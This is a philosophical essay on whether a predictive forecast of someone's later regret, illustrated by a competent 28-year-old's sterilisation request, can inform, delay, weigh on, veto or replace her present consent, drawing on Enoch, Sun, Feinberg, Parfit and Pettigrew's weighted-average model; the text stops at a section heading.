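# Whether a Forecast of a Person's Future Preferences Can Carry Authority over an Irreversible Present Decision

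## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A forecast of future preferences is a prediction of what somebody will later want. It can come from the person, from a relative or a doctor, from statistics about similar people, or from a model fitted to the person's own records and writings. Such forecasts become contentious when a competent adult wants to do something irreversible and is predicted to later wish they had not. Few would object to telling the person about the forecast, but people disagree about whether it can also count against the choice whatever the person thinks of it, block the choice, or replace the person's agreement.

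Suppose that Ana, who is 28 and mentally competent, does not want children and asks a gynaecologist to sterilise her. The gynaecologist enters her details into a predictive model, which gives a 20% chance that, if she has the operation, she will later wish it undone. Ana reads the figure and still wants the operation. The figure is plausible, since *Contraceptive Pearl*, by Schwarz and Treder, cites survey data in which 21.3% of US people with a tubal sterilisation wanted a reversal in 2022–2023. Ana's request is not unusual either. *Doctor Knows Best?*, a case published in the bioethics journal *The Hastings Center Report*, describes a gynaecologist who worries that a very young patient with a similar request may change her mind. The gynaecologist asks an ethics committee whether to do as the patient asks or suggest that she wait at least six months.

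### What the forecast could do

The most modest use of the 20% figure is to inform Ana's own decision. Her doctor tells her the figure and explains where it comes from, and she decides how much weight to give it. She may find a one-in-five chance of later wishing the operation undone acceptable, or she may find it too high. Even this use raises the question of what the doctor must disclose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* sets out three legal standards of disclosure: what professionals conventionally mention, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and what this particular patient would find pertinent given her own idea of a good life. Professional convention probably wouldn't cover a brand-new model, but a reasonable patient would probably still want to hear about it. If Ana thinks predictions of her wishes are worthless, the third standard might not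 require the doctor to mention it.

A forecast could also delay Ana's operation. US federal programmes already make everyone wait, without using a forecast. The eCFR's *Sterilization of a mentally competent individual aged 21 or older* requires at least 30 days and at most 180 between consent and operation, with a shorter minimum of 72 hours for premature delivery or emergency abdominal surgery. A forecast-based rule might ask Ana to wait six months and a woman with a 3% chance of changing her mind to wait one. Such a delay differs from a refusal as long as no one can keep renewing it and Ana's continued wish is enough once it ends.

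Giving the forecast weight is a bigger step, because someone must then count the later wish as a consideration in its own right, whereas before Ana was free to ignore it. Suppose, crudely, that the operation benefits Ana by an amount B if she never wishes it undone, and harms her by an amount L if she does. Counting both at full value, the operation comes out ahead when 0.8 × B is greater than 0.2 × L, which means the loss must be less than four times the benefit. So even someone who takes the 20% entirely seriously still has to judge how bad the regret would be, and whether Ana's present wish deserves extra weight because she is the one deciding. It also matters a great deal who does the weighing. The decision is still Ana's if she does it herself, out of a sense of duty to her own future, but a committee would treat her wish as one input among others.

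A veto is the power to stop an act without the power to order one, and a veto based on a probability needs a cut-off. Suppose a hospital refuses sterilisation whenever the predicted chance that a patient will change their mind is 10% or more. Ana's score is 20%, so the hospital refuses her. If the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 20% of people who score 20% change their minds, then out of every hundred women with Ana's score, the rule refuses about eighty who would never have wanted the operation undone in order to protect about twenty who would.

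Until recently, part of England had something close to a regret veto. Leah Spasova, a psychologist from Oxfordshire, asked her local NHS funding body to pay for sterilisation. The body did not routinely fund the operation for women, citing the risk of regret, but it routinely funded vasectomy for eligible men without raising that concern. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Women refused sterilisation because they might regret it* (2026) called this approach unfair, inconsistent and based on subjective reasoning. It pointed to clinical guidance that the risk of regret should be addressed through counselling, not blanket exclusion. The body no longer treats regret as a ground for refusal. The finding rests largely on the unequal treatment of women and men and on the body's failure to explain why it departed from the guidance, so it does not establish that predicted regret can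 never block an operation. The policy also applied to women as a class and involved no forecast about Spasova herself. A personalised model would provide such a forecast, but would not settle whether to refuse her the operation.

The most ambitious role for a forecast is to substitute for consent. Suppose instead that Ana refuses the operation, and the model gives a 95% chance that she would be glad of it afterwards. If a forecast could count as consent, a surgeon could operate over her objection. Stated that baldly, the idea is repellent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a milder version as a serious challenge to the consent requirement: patients may one day refuse treatments that highly reliable algorithms predict people like them will be glad to have had. Medicine also has a practice that looks similar. When a patient arrives unconscious and nobody can discover her wishes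 in time, doctors treat her on the basis of "presumed consent". Some critics call this a fiction, since she has agreed to nothing. On a more charitable reading, it means that she would presumably have agreed had she been able to decide. That is a claim about what she would choose now if she could, not about whether she would be glad later, and Ana can decide now and has refused.

### Why irreversibility matters

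If Ana had asked for an intrauterine device, a removable contraceptive, the forecast would hardly matter. If she wanted children at 35, she could have the device taken out, so nobody would need to guess her preference seven years earlier. Sterilisation can sometimes be reversed, but the surgery fails often enough that doctors tell patients to consider it permanent. By the time Ana is 35, her opinion may come too late to change anything. A forecast is the closest anyone can get to knowing that opinion while it could still affect the decision, and this is most of the appeal of giving forecasts some power.

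Gerald Dworkin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares the body with a house. If an architect ignores your wishes and you dislike the house, you can move, but "I cannot move from my body". The comparison helps to explain why patients should have the say over their medical treatment. It equally supports giving weight to Ana's future preferences, because at 40 she cannot move out of her body either.

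Refusing or delaying the operation is not always the safe course when there is doubt, because refusal can be irreversible too. If the hospital turns Ana away at 28 and she becomes pregnant at 30, she will either have a child or end the pregnancy, and she can undo neither. *Permanent Contraception* (2024), from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, tells the college's members to regard the operation as time-sensitive and medically indicated, not elective, and to set no thresholds based on age or number of children. The operation is still normally harder to correct than a refusal, because a woman who is refused can usually ask again next year, whereas a sterilised woman cannot get her fertility back by asking. How much harder depends on how long the refusal lasts and what happens to her in the meantime.

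The model's output is also incomplete. The 20% is a conditional forecast, a prediction of what Ana will want if she has the operation. Nobody has asked the model how likely she would be, if refused, to wish she had been sterilised at 28. If that probability were 60%, a rule based only on the 20% would expose her to the larger risk to avoid the smaller one.

### Consent, capacity and authority

Consent here means one person's agreement to let another do something to them, under some description of what it is. Ana's consent permits a surgeon to make a cut in her abdomen that would otherwise be battery. Consent is valid only if it is informed, voluntary and given by someone with the capacity to decide. Whether it is voluntary can depend on concrete details. For example, the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires whoever obtains a patient's consent to a federally funded sterilisation to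 certify that they told her she would lose no federal benefits by deciding against it.

A patient's refusal has more power than her agreement. She can stop an intervention however many physicians recommend it, even if she agreed to it earlier. Her consent permits the intervention but does not oblige any particular surgeon to perform it or any health service to pay for it. So a hospital that turns Ana down because of a forecast does not violate her consent in the way it would by operating against her will. It may still wrong her by taking over a decision that ought to be hers, and the argument about vetoes is largely about that possibility. Ana can withdraw her consent up to the moment of the operation, but if she wishes at 40 that she had never had it, that does not mean the surgeon operated without permission.

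Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision. Under Part 1 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it (a short time will do), use or weigh it, and communicate a decision by any means. The test does not depend on whether the decision is a good one, or whether the person will stand by it in ten years. A forecast can enter the test only as relevant information, which includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding one way or another, or of not deciding. A one-in-five chance of later wanting her fertility back is arguably such a consequence, so Ana should be able to understand and weigh it, though she need not give it the weight her doctor would. A clinician who treats her lack of interest in the figure as proof that she cannot weigh it is using the forecast to veto her decision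 without saying so.

The remaining distinction is between evidence and authority. A gale forecast gives a ship's captain a good reason to stay in port. If the forecasters' gale warnings come true 99 times in 100 instead of 80, she has a better reason, but the decision is still hers. If the harbourmaster closes the port, she has to stay even if she is sure the weather will hold, because the order comes from someone entitled to give it.

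Philosophers draw the same distinction with the terms theoretical and practical authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a theoretical authority's judgement, such as a doctor's diagnosis, is a reason to believe something, while a practical authority's directives are reasons to act. Most theorists hold that a legitimate directive binds because of its source, whatever its content. On Joseph Raz's influential account, it also pre-empts some of the person's own reasons for or against the act, which means the person sets those reasons aside instead of weighing the directive alongside them.

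The model's 20% can plausibly claim theoretical authority. If the model has a good record, Ana ought to believe the figure, much as she ought to believe a diagnosis. Decision authority, the standing to settle what may be done, needs a separate argument. A hospital could write a rule that makes the forecast grounds for a veto, just as a harbourmaster could close the port whenever the predicted wind passes a certain force. The authority would then lie with the rule and the people who made it. Those people would owe Ana a justification, and how much the model's accuracy can contribute to it is an open question.

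### Selves and directions in time

Writers on this subject often refer to "earlier" and "later selves". This is usually shorthand, so Ana's later self is Ana at 40, and the term implies only that she may want different things then. Some philosophers mean more by it. Richard Pettigrew, in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), proposes that someone facing a choice that will change their values should think of themselves as a collective of past, present and future selves, in which the present self holds the power to decide until it hands that power on.

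A patient normally has the final word about her own body, except when her choice would put third parties in severe danger. If later selves were literally other people, Ana at 40 would be a third party, and sterilising Ana at 28 might fall under that exception. So might much else that people do in their twenties, such as taking up smoking or having a child. Most of the arguments do not depend on later selves being other people. The problem arises whenever one person has different wishes at different times and only the earlier wishes can still affect an act. Some objections to interference require Ana to be one person, since they appeal to her right to run risks with her own life.

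One stage of a life can also govern another in two directions, which are easy to confuse. If Ana, at 28, signs a document refusing tube feeding should she ever have advanced dementia, she has made an advance directive. The earlier person decides for a later one who cannot yet speak and may be unable to decide when the time comes. A self-binding directive, in which a patient asks doctors to treat her during a future psychiatric episode even if she then refuses, works in the same direction. In the sterilisation case, a prediction about the later person instead limits the earlier one, who is present, competent and objecting.

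The law's acceptance of advance directives therefore supports a forecast veto less than it may seem to. A directive records a decision its author made, whereas the 20% is only an estimate, and the later Ana has decided nothing. A directive also normally takes effect once its author has lost capacity and someone or something else must settle the matter, but Ana at 28 can still decide for herself.

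The strictest of the main positions is that only the present, competent person can authorise or forbid the act, and that they may use a forecast as evidence however they like. Others hold that the present person ought to give the later self's predicted wishes weight in their own right, even if nobody may enforce this. Defenders of dual approval would let an irreversible act go ahead only if both the person and a model of their later self approve. Those who favour precommitment and binding advance directives hold that an actual earlier decision can outrank later wishes, while their critics give priority to the person's wishes when the decision takes effect. Some supporters of preference predictors, algorithms that estimate which treatment a patient would choose, think that a sufficiently accurate prediction can help others decide for someone who has lost the capacity to choose.

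## The view that only the present person can consent

On the strictest view, the gynaecologist may tell Ana about the 20% and discuss it with her, but if she understands the figure and still wants the operation, nobody may use the forecast to refuse her. Likewise, if she refuses an operation that the model predicts she would be glad of, nobody may operate. Defenders of this view have four main arguments, and some support more of it than others. For example, a reason for not treating a forecast as consent may have little bearing on whether a hospital can refuse an operation because of one.

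### Predicting consent does not give it

When Ana consents to the operation, she performs an act that exercises a power, and a power has no effect until its holder uses it. Predicting that she will agree does not use it for her. If these premises are right, a more accurate prediction can't help, because even a perfect prediction of an act is not the act. The philosopher David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, illustrates the worry with a thirsty person, who gets no relief from the fact that there would have been water in other circumstances.

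The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar point against John Rawls in *The Original Position* (1973). Rawls had defended principles of justice on the ground that people would agree to them if they did not know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he did not know it was valuable, and he finds out on Tuesday. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell at that price on Wednesday because he would have agreed on Monday. Using a forecast as consent would apply the same reasoning to a later agreement, holding Ana at 28 to one she might give at 40, after twelve years she has not yet lived through.

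Dworkin also doubted that predicted agreement adds anything to the reasons behind it. If a poker deck turns out to be a card short, a player might argue for abandoning the hand by saying that everyone would have agreed to this beforehand, when the real argument is that abandoning it is fair. Similarly, if Ana would be glad of an operation because it would end her pain, her doctor can simply talk to her about the pain. Enoch thinks this objection goes too far as a general rule. When a patient is unconscious, it may be enough that she would have accepted a transfusion, and her doctor need not know whether she would have done so because she feared death or because she wanted to finish a philosophy paper.

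Emergency treatment of unconscious patients is the obvious counterexample to the argument, since hardly anyone thinks a doctor does wrong by giving such a patient a transfusion.

In such emergencies, English law does not rely on the patient's consent. No clinician can consent on behalf of an adult patient, but doctors may treat one who lacks capacity when the treatment is necessary and in the patient's best interests. Doctors who have time to assess those interests complete a "consent form". *The ear the tube and the testis*, an NHS trust's legal note, calls that name misleading because the patient cannot consent.

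That explains why the doctor may act, but it leaves something out, as a pair of cases from Enoch shows. Two unconscious patients need the same transfusion and would benefit equally. One would accept it, while the other is a Christian Scientist deeply committed to refusing transfusions. Enoch is not sure that treating the second patient would be wrong, but is sure that the two cases differ morally. Neither patient has consented and their medical interests are the same, so the difference seems to lie in what each would have said, and predicted consent apparently matters morally.

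Enoch's explanation is that consent protects two things. One is a person's ability to live by her own deep commitments, and a good guess about what she would say can help protect this. The other is sovereignty, meaning her right to the last say over certain matters. If Enoch asks for the salt at dinner and his daughter refuses to pass it because she is worried about his health, none of his deep commitments is at stake, but the decision is still his. A guess about what he would have chosen is useless because he has already chosen. Others must do their best to follow an unconscious patient's commitments because she cannot have the last say, but Ana is awake and has made a decision.

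The emergency case also differs from Ana's because it gives weight to what the patient would have wanted at the time, even against what he actually wants afterwards. Dworkin accepts that predicted consent can help to justify a transfusion because it shows which way the patient's will was inclined when the doctor had to act. In his example, the patient later condemns the doctor, perhaps after a religious conversion, and the prediction still helps to justify what the doctor did. The case may support using preference predictors for unconscious patients, but it does not support relying on a forecast of what Ana will want at 40.

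Enoch thinks overriding the Christian Scientist is more serious than overriding a conscious patient who refuses a transfusion only from a fear of needles that the patient regards as alien to himself. He thinks overriding the second patient might even be permissible. Supporters of forecasts could argue that a wish Ana is likely to lose is shallow in the same way, but a predicted change of mind is poor evidence of that, because people also lose their deepest commitments. For example, a Christian Scientist who will leave her church at 50 may be wholly sincere in her faith at 30.

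### Consent that nobody can withdraw

If a prediction could stand in for consent, Ana would need to be able to withdraw it. In *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?* (*Philosophers' Imprint*, 2025), Angela Sun argues that consent to serious interference with one's body is valid only while one can revoke it. Her main example is a viral video from 2013, in which a woman named Jessica stands at the edge of a cliff, about to swing into a canyon on a rope. Terrified, she tells her boyfriend, Clayton, not to push her. He assures her that he won't, keeps urging her to jump, and then pushes her. Jessica later revealed that she had told him earlier that day to push her if she could not jump, and that she was glad he did. Sun thinks he still wronged her, because she had withdrawn her consent by the time he pushed.

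Sun has two arguments for this, one of which is about information. To give consent that no later refusal could cancel, Jessica would have to know how she was going to feel at the edge, which she could not fully know until she got there. Similarly, someone who tries on a dress may know everything about it and still be badly placed to promise to wear it unaltered in a year, because her body or taste may change. Jessica's earlier consent was valid, but only until she took it back.

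The other argument, on which Sun relies more heavily, is about bodily integrity. Sun holds that consent protects both our calm, considered choices and our experience of our own bodies when somebody acts on them. A panicking person has as much of that experience to lose as a calm one, so nobody has the authority to take away her later self's power to say stop. Sun accepts that overriding a refusal may still be right, all things considered, as when a family commits a suicidal relative to hospital against her will. But Sun thinks the guilt the family feels is a response to a real infringement.

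Not everyone shares Sun's judgement about frightened people. She discusses a case from the philosopher Tom Dougherty in which a patient agrees to surgery without anaesthetic and then, in agony, asks the surgeon to stop. Dougherty thinks the surgeon may plausibly carry on because pain has distorted the patient's judgement, but Sun thinks carrying on would be a violation. Their disagreement does not affect Ana's case, because Dougherty also holds that the present refusal of a person of sound mind generally defeats their earlier consent.

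Now suppose that a hospital counts the model's 95% as consent to an operation Ana refuses. Either her refusal cancels this consent or it does not. If it does, the forecast has added nothing, because the hospital needed her agreement all along. If it does not, the hospital is relying on consent that she cannot withdraw, and she is worse off than Jessica, who had at least once said yes. Sun describes a surgeon in a similar position. A patient with a broken nose agrees to repairs and clearly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting whether patients will like their results, does the cosmetic work anyway, and the patient loves his new nose. Sun thinks that the surgeon seriously wronged him, and the surgeon's skill at prediction does nothing to weaken that judgement. (Whether the patient's approval afterwards could make a difference is a separate dispute, about subsequent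 consent.)

A veto is not presented as consent, so Sun's argument does not apply to it directly, but a related complaint does. If a surgeon thinks that Ana will change her mind, Ana can ask why and reply, perhaps by saying that she has watched her friends become parents and has only become more certain. The surgeon can then be persuaded, or can explain why not. If a model's score settles the matter, Ana can have an error in her records corrected, but she has nobody to persuade. Even a model that could converse like Ana at 40 would not solve this. If Ana got it to change its answer, that would show that its output depends on what she types, but it would not show that she had convinced a woman of 40.

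A hospital could meet this complaint by letting Ana appeal to a panel of people. The panel would then decide, using the forecast as evidence, and the hospital would have to defend giving the panel that power. Those who want to override Ana must also justify their decision, whereas a patient needs no good argument to refuse, and Jessica's terror was reason enough.

### A later person who may never exist

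Another argument is that only an existing person can give or withhold consent. When Ana asks for the operation, no 40-year-old Ana exists, and the woman she becomes at 40 may be nothing like the one whose regret the model predicts. Anyone who claimed to speak for Ana's later self would have to speak for all the women she might become, and by the model's estimate, most of them would not regret the operation.

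Paddy McQueen's *Autonomy, age and sterilisation requests* argues that a patient may not change and that, even if she does, her later wishes have no automatic priority. McQueen quotes Piers Benn and Martin Lupton's remark that "it is possible to become more foolish as life progresses". He also cites a study of 11,232 women by Hillis and colleagues, in which 20.3% of those sterilised at 30 or younger expressed regret within 14 years, compared with 6.3% of women without children. Ana belongs to both groups, so a forecaster could put her chance of regret at about one in five or about one in sixteen, depending on which group they use.

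Ana at 40 cannot approve or forbid anything now because she does not exist yet, but that does not show that her interests count for nothing. A company that buries toxic waste that will leak in a century may wrong people who are not yet born. Uncertain harms matter too, since a driver should slow down near a school even if no child is likely to run out.

### The right to make one's own mistakes

The broadest argument is that competent adults are entitled to make mistakes with their own lives. It assumes that Ana's choice mainly concerns herself and is voluntary, and adds the moral premise that other people may not interfere with such a choice for the chooser's own good. If these premises are true, a forecast of regret is irrelevant, because it only predicts a harm to herself that Ana has a right to risk.

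John Stuart Mill is the classic source for the moral premise. *Mill versus Paternalism* reads him as asserting an absolute ban on paternalism, though he made an exception for people who sell themselves into slavery. Even a strict opponent of paternalism can allow some interference. In Mill's example, a passer-by may hold back a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since the man presumably does not want to fall into the river.

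Joel Feinberg, a twentieth-century legal philosopher, turned this thought into a general rule. *Mill versus Paternalism* quotes his view, which is that the state may stop people from harming themselves only if they are acting largely against or without their own will, or if it has to step in briefly to find out whether they are. Philosophers call this soft paternalism. According to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, by his critic Richard Arneson, Feinberg opposed hard paternalism, which is interference with a fully voluntary choice for the person's own good.

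The distinction between soft and hard paternalism helps in judging waiting periods. A doctor who asks Ana to wait a month to find out whether her wish is settled, or whether a partner is pressing her, is a soft paternalist. It is hard paternalism if the doctor already knows that her wish is settled but makes her wait three more years, hoping she will change her mind because women often do around 30.

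Feinberg's view also explains why a better forecast would not justify overriding a person's present decision. According to Heidi Malm's *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005), he treated personal sovereignty as "an all or nothing concept". Neither a large harm to oneself nor the small amount of coercion needed to prevent it would justify interference. Raising the forecast from 20% to 90% increases the expected harm, but Feinberg does not weigh that harm against sovereignty.

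Many people will find this position hard to accept in extreme cases. Suppose a model with an excellent record gave a 99.9% chance that Ana would spend forty years in misery over an operation from which she expects only a slight convenience. Feinberg's rule would let others question her closely, but if her choice proved voluntary, they would have to let her go ahead. Those who instead treat her sovereignty as very weighty but not absolute concede that a sufficiently accurate and dire forecast could justify a veto, though a 20% chance of regret would fall far short.

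Part of the disagreement is about what consent is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several grounds for requiring informed consent, including protection from harm, self-ownership, freedom from domination and personal integrity. If protection were the only ground, a forecaster who knew Ana's future interests better than she did would have a serious claim to decide for her. But her ownership of her body does not depend on how well she can predict how she will feel about it.

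Feinberg was writing about what the law may forbid, so his argument does not show that a surgeon must agree to operate. In *A Defence of Voluntary Sterilisation*, McQueen (2019) accepts that patients have no general right to demand treatment. He therefore adds the premise that controlling whether and when one has children is so important that doctors should provide a competent woman's preferred contraception unless they have strong reasons against it. He argues that permanence and possible regret are not strong enough reasons. Doctors help women to become pregnant through IVF, which also has permanent results, and the UK eligibility criteria he examined do not mention regret, although some people do regret having children.

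McQueen is also less permissive than Feinberg in one respect. In his earlier paper he defends decisions that a patient might regret, as long as they are justified when she makes them, and says that a doctor may refuse to sterilise somebody who plans to have children of her own. In his later paper he treats such a request as a sign that she is not competent to make it. The later explanation fits the strict view better, because a right to make mistakes would be worth little if it covered only justified choices.

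### Deciding for someone who cannot reply

The main objection to the strict view is that Ana's 40-year-old self will also live with the decision but cannot speak until it is too late. Sun criticises Jessica for trying to silence her future self, and someone could bring the same charge against Ana. Jessica's later self could at least beg Clayton not to push her. If we have no authority to stop our later selves from protecting their bodies, it is fair to ask why we may permanently alter those bodies before those selves can object.

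Part of the answer is that Sun's principle concerns consent to something that has not yet happened. Ana's operation is irreversible, but she can withdraw her consent until the surgeon begins. The surgeon is therefore not operating without consent, but this does not show that Ana has treated her later self well.

A better reply is that Ana has duties of care to her later self, which she can fulfil while remaining the only person who decides. Parents choose schools, homes and sometimes surgery for children too young to have a view. They must take the child's future into account, but the adult the child will become has no say in the decision. Similarly, Ana ought to find out how women in her position tend to feel later, think about whether a removable device would be enough, and consider how she would cope if she came to want children.

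Critics can press the comparison with parents, because a court can overrule parents who neglect their duties. Defenders of the strict view then need a reason why nobody may overrule Ana in the same way. One reason is that Ana can make a competent decision of her own and a young child cannot. Another is that overruling Ana would give the decision to whoever set the cut-off for the model's score, not to the woman of 40, and that person has no better claim to represent the older woman than Ana has. These replies are good grounds for denying that there is a second decider, but they do not settle how much weight Ana should give the later woman's interests.

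### What the view allows

None of this is a reason to keep the forecast from Ana. McQueen thinks doctors may well have an ethical duty to warn a woman that she could change her mind about children and regret being sterilised. The case for telling Ana is especially strong because the operation is hard to undo. Sun observes that shoppers take more care over a sweater when all sales are final. If the model has a respectable record, a careful person would want to know its figure.

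An honest disclosure has to include more than the number. Ana should hear what the model counts as regret, since researchers measure it in different ways. Hillis and colleagues asked women whether they still thought sterilisation had been a good choice, which does not show how strong or lasting any regret was. Ana also needs to know which women the model compares her with, how likely she would be to regret going without the operation, and what she could do if she changed her mind after having it. McQueen reports that between 20% and 70% of reversals lead to a successful pregnancy, depending on the method of sterilisation, and that the NHS rarely offers them.

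A counsellor can go further and ask what might change her mind, such as a new partner who wants children. McQueen imagines a woman in her late twenties who has thought this through. She accepts that she might regret the operation, believes she would cope, and has considered adopting or fostering. Her doctor may disagree and tell her so.

The doctor may also check that the patient has understood, and a misunderstanding is a good reason to stop. McQueen's examples include a woman who thinks the operation is easily reversed and one whose severe postnatal depression prevents her from reflecting on what she values. A high forecast score is a reason to check that the patient knows what she is choosing. Once she has shown that she does, the score is not a reason to keep asking.

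Doctors can in effect veto a request by never finishing the counselling. Holly Brockwell wrote in the *Guardian* that she first asked for sterilisation at 26. Doctors told her she was too young and would regret it, and she was 30 before they approved her request. Leah Spasova, whose complaint led to the English ruling on regret, said services had passed her back and forth for ten years. In the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's account of the case, she describes the funding body's refusal as "taking on liability for my feelings".

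## The view that the later self has a claim on the decision

Even if only Ana is entitled to decide about the operation, she can still owe something to the woman she will be at 40. Several philosophers think she owes that woman a great deal. They hold that the older woman's wishes count in their own right, so Ana would be making a mistake, and perhaps doing wrong, if she believed the forecast but gave it no weight. A few add that other people may act on those wishes before the older woman exists.

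### Why a later wish might matter now

Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) starts from ordinary prudence. Someone who will need to speak Italian in Rome in six weeks has a reason to begin lessons today, even if lessons don't interest them now. Nagel explains this by arguing that reasons are not tied to particular times. On this view, if Ana will have a reason at 40 to want her fertility, she already has a reason to keep it. To deny this, she would have to treat her later life as less real than her present one.

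The Italian case is easy because the traveller's values stay the same. Nagel found it harder to say what a young person who loves risk and spontaneity owes to an older self who will prefer security and status. A young person who thinks those later values are mistaken can expect to hold them one day and still deny that there will be good reasons to. Ana could say the same about wanting children, though less comfortably, since she presumably doesn't think everyone who wants children is mistaken. She could not say it about chronic pain after surgery, because she does not want to be in pain at any age. So Nagel's argument works better for needs that remain when a person's values change than for the new values themselves.

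In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argues that what matters is psychological connectedness, the overlap of memories, beliefs, intentions and character between one time and another. Because this overlap usually weakens over decades, he thinks people may rationally care less about a distant "successive self".

Parfit uses this to argue that great imprudence is morally wrong, so it may not excuse Ana. He imagines a boy who starts smoking, hardly caring that he may suffer greatly fifty years later. If the old man is in some ways like another person to the boy, then making him suffer for a small pleasure is in some ways like making another person suffer. Parfit adds that others should sometimes prevent great imprudence, even by coercion, because autonomy does not include a right to inflict great harm on oneself for no good reason.

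That argument moves directly from the later self's interests to a veto, but only when the harm is great and the person has no good reason for risking it. Ana has a good reason, since she wants to avoid pregnancy for the next two decades. Her case also differs from the smoker's because almost any old man would mind having lung cancer, whereas the model predicts that most of the women Ana might become would not mind having been sterilised.

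Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) argues that you should compare how you would feel about each life while living it, and that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant. Suppose you know that if you marry you will wish you were single, and if you stay single you will wish you were married. A rule of avoiding regret cannot help you choose. By this argument, Ana should compare how content she would be at 40 if she were sterilised and if the hospital had turned her away. She can't learn either from the model's 20%, because she might wish the operation undone and still be happier than she would have been without it.

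### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew's book *Choosing for Changing Selves* offers the most developed proposal. It compares the collective of selves described in his Open for Debate essay of the same title to a corporation, with the present self as the chief executive who should decide on behalf of all the members.

To do this, the present self scores each option a as follows:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × [α₁U₁(a) + α₂U₂(a) + … + αₙUₙ(a)]

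Here s is a possible course of events, including how the person's values develop, and P(s | a) is how likely the present self thinks s is if she chooses option a. The utilities U₁ to Uₙ measure how strongly each of her successive selves in s values the result. The weights α₁ to αₙ cannot be negative and must add up to one. She averages her selves' valuations within each possible future using these weights, then averages across futures according to how likely they are. She should choose the option with the highest score.

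The probabilities come from the decider's present self alone, while the utilities come from all her selves. Pettigrew defends this difference by arguing that all the selves want true beliefs, so none of them can object if the decider relies on her own best estimates. Their values differ, however, so a later self could object if the decider used only her own values. A forecast therefore enters the formula through P. Improving the model gives Ana better probabilities but does not change α, the share of the decision that her later self should have.

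There are other ways to combine several people's values, but Pettigrew chooses averaging because he thinks a compromise should not be further from the parties than it has to be. Suppose one self values two options at 10 and 2, and another values them at 0 and 9. If we plot these pairs as points on a graph, a compromise of 6 and 4.8 is closer to both selves than a compromise of 5 and 2. The closer compromise is a weighted average of the selves' values, with 60% of the weight on the first self. Pettigrew shows that for any compromise that isn't a weighted average, there is another that is closer to every self, and that this is never true of a weighted average. The proof depends on measuring distance in the ordinary geometrical way, which he supports with five further conditions.

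The proof cannot show that Ana's later self deserves any weight, because a weighted average can give the present self a weight of one and everybody else zero. The case for giving the later self weight has to rest on the idea that she would have a legitimate complaint if Ana ignored her.

### Ana's decision in numbers

Suppose Ana values the two options as follows, with all figures on the same scale. For simplicity, she ignores her past selves, treats her future as a single later self, and assumes that the operation will not affect what she comes to want.

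| | Ana now | Later self, content | Later self, regretful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterilisation | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| No sterilisation | 2 | 4 | 9 |

With a 20% chance of regret, the later self values sterilisation at 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 on average, and not being sterilised at 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5. If Ana gives her present and later selves equal weight, sterilisation scores 8.2 and not being sterilised scores 3.5. Sterilisation scores higher whatever the weights are, because even the later self favours it on average.

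With a 60% chance of regret, the later self's average scores are 3.2 for sterilisation and 7 for no sterilisation, so the two selves now disagree. At equal weights the operation still scores higher, by 6.6 to 4.5, because Ana's present preference is stronger than her later self's average preference. If the later self's weight is w, the operation scores lower only when 3.8 × w is greater than 8 × (1 − w), or when w exceeds about 0.68.

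| Chance of regret | Weight the later self needs for the operation to lose |
|---|---|
| 20% | No weight is enough |
| 40% | More than 0.87 |
| 60% | More than 0.68 |
| 80% | More than 0.56 |
| 100% | More than 0.47 |

On these figures, the weights make no difference when the probability of regret is below about 31%. Above that, the forecast alone can't settle the decision, because the answer also depends on the weights. Two people could agree that the chance of regret is 60% and still disagree about the operation because one gives the later self half the weight and the other gives her three-quarters. For someone who gave her only 0.4, even certain regret would not be decisive.

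The result also depends on how many selves Ana divides her future into, even if nothing else about her or the forecast changes. If she counts each decade as a self and expects to live five more decades, weighting all six selves equally gives the later ones five-sixths of the total, or about 0.83. If the 60% forecast and the figures in the table hold for each of those later decades, the operation then scores worse than the alternative.

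### Choosing the weights

Pettigrew thinks rationality places almost no limits on the weights, but he suggests some considerations that might reasonably guide them, mostly drawn from Parfit's idea of connectedness. Ana might give more weight to selves who share more of her memories and beliefs, or whose values are closer to hers. She might also owe something to past selves whose sacrifices she now benefits from.

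He considers giving every self equal weight but does not think reason requires it. One problem is alienation, because a person who had to count the wishes of her self fifty years from now as heavily as her present ones could find that her decisions had little to do with what she cared about. Another is that equal weights make it too easy to abandon one's values. Someone living under an oppressive regime could sometimes score higher by learning to like it than by working to change it.

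The philosopher Arif Ahmed objects to unequal weights because, if Ana always favours her present self, she may pay for a sterilisation at 28 and a reversal at 40, and end up worse off than if she had done neither. In Pettigrew's own example, someone pays for a ticket to one musical in the morning, then pays again in the afternoon to swap it for a ticket they could have had free. He accepts that changing preferences can cost people money but denies that this makes them irrational. If Ana had held the same preference throughout, she would have saved the money, but she would have had to go against what she wanted at 28 or at 40.

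Weighting selves by the closeness of their values strongly affects Ana's case. By the same geometrical measure, her regretful later self is more than four times as far from her present values as her content later self. Suppose she therefore gives the content self a weight of 0.5 and the regretful self 0.2, with the rest going to her present self in each case. With these weights, sterilisation wins by 8.4 to about 3.2 at a 60% chance of regret. Even if regret were certain, it would win by 8 to 3.4.

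Pettigrew sees this as an advantage in a case that resembles Ana's. Fernando can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do it now but knows he will oppose it when he retires. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit the money and not give in merely because his retired self will object very strongly. If a self's weight depends on how close its values are to the present self's, a more extreme objection comes from a more distant self and so counts for less. That seems right when the later self is greedy, but much worse when she is a woman of 40 who desperately wants a child, since the strength of her wish would reduce the weight her younger self has to give it.

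### What the formula leaves open

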